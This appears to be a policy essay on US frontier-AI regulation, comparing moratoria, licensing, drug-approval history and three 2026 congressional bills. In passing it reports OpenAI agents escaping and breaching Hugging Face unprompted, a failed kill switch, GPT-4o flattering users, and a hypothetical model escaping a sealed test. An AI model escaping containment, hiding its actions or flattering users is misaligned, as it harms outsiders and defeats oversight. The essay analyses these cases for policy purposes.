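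However, nobody can tell in advance whether a particular training run will produce superintelligence, so a ban on it has to be enforced through something measurable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and make countries register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so hiding one small cluster would achieve little. But the limit would stop a lot of harmless work. DeepSeek-V3 would have broken it, and so would the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. The limit would also have to keep falling as methods improved.

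The condition for lifting the ban is also vague. The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus. AI researchers disagree about nearly all the relevant questions, so a determined minority might keep the ban in force for decades.

In 2026 people inside AI companies began making parts of the argument. Amodei proposed a slowdown, and some of the employees who spoke to reporters in November wanted training to stop. They are harder to dismiss as ill-informed than outside campaigners, but they would still have to persuade other companies and governments to join them.

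Scientists have kept to a moratorium before. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories largely complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next February. The pause lasted months and involved a fairly small group of scientists. Few of them stood to lose money by waiting, whereas frontier AI developers would.

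### Five objections and their replies

Neel Guha and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that governments lack the expertise and agreed technical standards that licensing needs, so a licence might not reduce the harms it was meant to prevent. The withdrawal of Fable supports this argument. If Anthropic's tests were right, officials removed a model worldwide over abilities that much weaker models already had, because they had not compared it with those models or did not think the comparison mattered.

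The best reply is that a regulator learns by having to make decisions, and that it can require applicants to supply evidence. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of a bypass like the one in June. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. A shared scale would have made the argument in June much shorter, though regulators should be wary of adopting one that the companies wrote for themselves.

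Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and his co-authors in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee how people will use it. He argued that the only way to make such a model "safe" is to keep it from most people, which would make the companies and officials who still have full access far more powerful than everyone else. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

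Supporters of licensing can answer that the cost of training already limits frontier development to a few companies, and that a rule on use would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because no user had told them to attack anyone. But Howard predicted the summer of 2026 rather well. Officials and developers together chose which organisations could use the strongest models, and the names of those organisations are secret. A licensing law could reduce this danger by requiring the licensing authority to publish its criteria and by limiting how long a model may be available only to selected customers.

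Limits on what may be built face a constitutional objection in the United States that they do not face in Europe. American courts are very hostile to prior restraint, the official prohibition of speech before it happens, and computer code can be speech. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges found in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licences for encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build constitutional protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings have left little room to regulate models with published weights.

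Licensing can survive this objection, but perhaps in a weaker form. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require licenses for films only if the censor decided quickly, went promptly to court and bore the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. Similar rules would have put Anthropic's case before a judge within days. They would also make the government prove that a model was dangerous, which would remove one of the main advantages of licensing. Limits on training runs, or on agents that act outside a test environment, are easier to defend because they regulate conduct more than publication.

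The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, is concerned that a licence becomes a formality if the company is not also liable for harm. This can happen with medical devices in the US. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device, which is meant to protect patients, prevents them from bringing most state lawsuits over its safety. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to fear being sued. Congress can avoid this by stating that a licence is no defence. The law on prescription drugs works much like that. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court ruled that approval of a drug's label did not protect the company from a lawsuit by a patient who had lost her arm.

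An American licence also does not bind a developer in China. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned in June that limits on American models could let Chinese rivals win in developing and selling competing ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blamed unclear rules for American companies' growing use of cheaper Chinese AI. The senators were criticising a political opponent, and many customers would choose a cheaper product anyway. But the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Amazon's report described Fable doing, so foreigners who lost access to Fable could still use the abilities that had alarmed officials.

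Models with published weights cause a related problem because nobody can withdraw them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on them, but only at the right chokepoints, or stages where a few suppliers control something everyone needs. Techdirt reports that the White House framework excludes open models. If so, officials review only models that a company could withdraw within hours, as Anthropic did.

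This objection is a good reason to extend limits to open models and to seek agreements with other countries, but a weaker reason to have no limits. OpenAI's agents came from an American company, and Hugging Face would have been no safer because a Chinese rival was free to take the same risk. American developers also sell their models around the world, so a fault in one can do harm that no foreign model would have done.

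### What drug approval cost and saved

Drug approval is the most thoroughly studied limit of this kind. A 1938 US law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. At the start of the 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application for thalidomide incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but in very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

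Trump's June order is closer to the 1938 drug law, since it gives officials a period to examine a model and then lets the developer go ahead. In practice, though, OpenAI waited for approval, as drug companies have done since 1962.

Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the 1962 law to about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He calculated that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescription drugs would have, and he found little sign that it had kept out ineffective drugs.

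Regulation did not cause the whole decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the US with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain over the 1960s. Something else was evidently making new drugs harder to find in both countries, but the law probably made the American decline about twice as steep.

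The benefits were also larger than Peltzman allowed. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Nearly a third of these medicines had been on sale without good evidence that they did what their makers promised, even though doctors, patients and courts had had years to notice.

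The effects of requiring approval depend heavily on how quickly officials decide. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA has accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs that the FDA approved in that period and later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later, which suggests that some reviewers rushed. Hiring more reviewers would be a safer way to speed up the review of AI models than shortening deadlines.

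Some differences between drugs and frontier AI weaken the case for similar limits on AI, and others strengthen it. Clinical trials are a well-understood way to find out whether a drug works, whereas evaluators of AI models still disagree about methods. A year's delay also matters more for a model, which might be obsolete by then. On the other hand, a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, doctors can stop prescribing it, and it cannot copy itself.

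The FDA is also much more accountable for its decisions than the officials who reviewed Fable. It publishes its standards and its reviews of the drugs it approves, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. It can also act well before a drug goes on sale. A company must send the FDA its plans before testing a new drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. Neither the June order nor any state law gives an official a similar chance to stop a developer from testing AI agents on computers that might be connected to the internet.

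## Proposed laws that combine accountability with limits

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them would also give officials a chance to stop a developer from using a new model internally.

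None of them is close to becoming law. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced his bill the next day. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals in the next one. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

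### What each bill would require

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the safety standard** | Mostly the developer, since there is no binding federal standard | The authority that approves releases | The government |
| **Who tests** | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| **Internal deployment** | Mainly a matter for outside audits | Approval applies to release | Evaluators test the model beforehand |
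| **Who can block a model** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on accountability. Rep. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under that version, the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to audits by private "independent verification organisations". *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license these organisations and have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for the frameworks. Officials could also suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation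 for American Innovation.

The July version also closes much of the gap that let the Hugging Face breach go unreported in California. Its summary counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, apparently even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape.

In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a set of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of micromanaging how companies develop models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, looked forward to a competitive market of verifiers. That market is also the bill's main risk. Unless the under secretary assigned the verifiers, developers would choose and pay them, which would give them the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had.

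Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on verifiers, but nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and point out that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That alone would be an improvement, because developers and courts could argue about a published law instead of a secret framework. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had also asked for a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies.

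The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest towards that idea. Government evaluators would work inside each company and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties, due process for developers, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said of the bill that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does.

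The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face. Rhode Island's bill on AI agents has a similar aim. Hashim and colleagues report no comparable liability rules in the other two bills. In Shavell's model, liability and a safety standard usually work better together than either does alone, but liability would add little to the SAFE AI Act's standards where the possible harm far exceeds what a developer could pay.

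All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force, which is a large change from the summer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The July bill would have overridden fewer, and Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". It would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the July bill but worried that state laws might lapse before their federal replacements were ready.

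That change may be why Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the earlier FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy, who wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

The most unusual power in the SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. The centre could also require a company to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people taking part.

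Suppose the centre bounded capabilities by letting a developer double its models' time horizon at most once every six months. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Under the bound, it would grow at most fourfold. Over 18 months, it would grow at most eightfold instead of 32-fold, though people checking the models would still have to work fast.

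A bound on inputs is easier to check but limits progress less reliably. Suppose a developer could at most double the computation it used for training each year. If researchers also kept halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months, as they did up to 2023, the developer's training runs after a year could achieve what would have taken 5.7 times the original computation at the start. The centre would have to keep tightening the bound to hold progress at the rate it wanted. A requirement for human oversight could work better, because a person needs time to understand and approve each experiment, however efficient the computers become.

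The developer would have good reasons to dispute a bound on capabilities. A test can underestimate a model's capabilities one month and overestimate them the next, and METR warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer could also appear to stay within its bound by testing a new model badly, though evaluators working inside the company might notice. Much would depend on whether the centre could insist on a tighter bound than the company offered, even if the White House, which has been asking the centre's officials for informal reports, objected.

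Most of these measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in the middle of 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, after the next presidential election. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow 32-fold in those 18 months, so the law would apply to models quite unlike those it was written for. Some delay is unavoidable because the centre would have to hire evaluators and write standards, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed only 180 days for its main rules. The time horizon would grow roughly threefold in that period. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately and would have to serve until the other measures began.

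### A kill switch and a duty of care

Two other efforts in Congress addressed smaller parts of the problem. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

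Requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models seems modest, since any sensible company would want that ability. A government order to halt a model achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out, and OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed in September. The requirement would be much harsher on developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot shut down other people's copies. California's S.B. 1047 had included a similar requirement.

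Senators from both parties were negotiating a broader bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it as early as the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described three main elements: the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By December it was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted as serious proposals.

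A duty of care and a blocking power would work well together. Courts could apply the duty to the many small harms that officials have no time to review, while officials used the blocking power only for a few dangerous releases. Overriding California's and New York's laws is harder to justify. A duty of care stays vague until courts have decided some cases, so if it replaced those laws immediately, developers might have fewer definite obligations for several years.

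### Anthropic's draft bill

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the danger exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the danger would also have to be imminent.

The figures resemble those in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which helps decide what a developer must assess and report, but Anthropic's draft would have used them to decide what the government could stop. A model that was certain to help criminals steal $900 million would have fallen below the threshold. The requirement that danger be imminent is an even bigger problem for published weights. The government might have to let a developer publish them and act only once someone was about to misuse them, when it would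 be too late to get them back.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject and forestall a stronger one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic responded that it would revise the draft.

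There is a respectable case for a high threshold. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on a weak legal basis, and a vague power to block whatever seems unsafe would make that easier to repeat. But a law can restrain officials in other ways, for example by requiring them to give reasons or letting a judge review the order within days. Those protections would also help a developer whose model did threaten 50 lives, and they would still let the government act against a model that would do $900 million of damage.

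### Amodei's principles

In his November essay, six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for considerably stricter legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, from running without people. The fifth principle is to control the overall pace of frontier development. The risk assessments, audits and evaluators would hold developers accountable, while the speed limits and pacing would restrict what they can do.

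Amodei still opposes stopping AI development. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He compares this period to the most treacherous stretch of a journey, where people should slow down enough to steer.

The speed limit, the most concrete part of the plan, would make developers wait after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14 days. It has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks.

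Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each generation using the previous one, and can do no useful work on the next while it waits.

| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own) | 134 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 |

The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then slow the company very little, but it would give safety staff time to examine a new model before it began to help develop its successor. The two-developer race would predict the difference between 14 days and 90 for a company that has to wait alone.

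An inspector can check a waiting period more easily than a limit on capabilities, because the check relies on dates and records of use instead of disputed test scores. But a developer that improved the same model in small steps might never trigger the waiting period, so the law would also have to define how much change makes a model new.

### Binding standards now, or the option to regulate later

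A coalition argued in a September 2026 letter that transparency is not enough without binding standards. California's experience supports this, because a developer there can follow a weak framework without breaking the law. The revised FRONTIER Act partly shares this weakness, because an audit against a developer's own framework can show only whether the developer followed it. Minimum requirements would help if they specified how safe a model must be, not just which headings the framework must contain.

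The main alternative to binding standards is a strategy called "radical optionality". The government would hold off on detailed rules until it knew more, because rules written too early may forbid the wrong thing. Meanwhile, it would train evaluators, collect incident reports and give officials the legal authority to act, so that they could respond quickly if the evidence became worrying.

Whether it is wise to wait before imposing rules depends on how likely the government is to learn of a danger in time. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous and would do 50 units of harm without rules. Imposing rules now would prevent the harm but delay benefits, a certain loss of 3 units. The government could instead prepare, at a loss of 0.5 units, and impose rules only if it learns that the models are dangerous. If it learns this in time in 90 per cent of the dangerous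 cases, the expected loss is 2.0 units, which is better than regulating at once. If it learns in time in only 70 per cent, the expected loss rises to 3.9 units. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the warning comes in time in at least about 80 per cent of the dangerous cases.

When GPT-4o flattered its users, the warning came within days. OpenAI took 55 days to recognise what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and by then the break-in was over. Someone who expects the next serious failure to resemble GPT-4o's should prefer to keep policy options open, while someone who expects AI agents to hide what they are doing should want standards in place first.

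The two approaches overlap more than their supporters' disagreement suggests. The draft SAFE AI Act permits the testing centre to limit capabilities but does not require it to, so this power is an option. Optionality also depends on the government having real authority when the warning comes, because two years of gathering information would give it no option if it could not order a halt.

### One failed test under three bills

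Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants its own researchers to start using it on Monday to write code. A tester runs the model 100 times in a sealed environment, and it escapes 4 times. The developer replies that the tester set up the environment badly and left a way out. Such mistakes do happen, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the tester is a private verifier, and no binding federal standard determines whether 4 escapes are too many. Any dispute would mostly be about whether the developer had followed its own framework. If the developer had promised only to "consider" such results, it could record its disagreement and go ahead, knowing that the verifier and the under secretary would see what it had done. That visibility makes the developer accountable, but the developer would face a limit only if officials decided that the model was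 dangerous enough to block, and the government would then have to make the case.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer needs approval to release the model but not to use it internally, so the licence requirement would not stop its researchers from using it. Officials could still try to use their power to block dangerous models, but the licensing process would not require them to review the disputed test until the developer applied to sell the model. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, because the model would stay off the market until the dispute was settled. By then, however, the developer might have spent months using the model to help write its successor.

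Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would run the test before internal deployment. If the federal standard allowed no escapes, the model would fail, and the developer would risk civil penalties if it used the model before fixing the fault or successfully challenging the result. Besides imposing this limit, the draft would hold both sides accountable. The developer would have to answer for any harm if the model later attacked an outsider, and the evaluators would have to defend their result if the developer challenged it.

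The obvious way to settle the argument is to repair the environment and repeat the test, but a binding standard can fail through a small concession about how the repeat is done. If the model really escapes 4 per cent of the time, there is less than a 2 per cent chance that another 100 runs will show no escapes. If the developer persuades the evaluators to save time by doing only 20 runs, that chance rises to 44 per cent.

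Timing could matter even more than procedure. The standard would probably not yet apply in the first 18 months after the SAFE AI Act became law, so the developer could start on Monday unless the commerce secretary issued an emergency order. To issue one, the secretary would have to treat four disputed escapes from a test environment as a serious and immediate danger.
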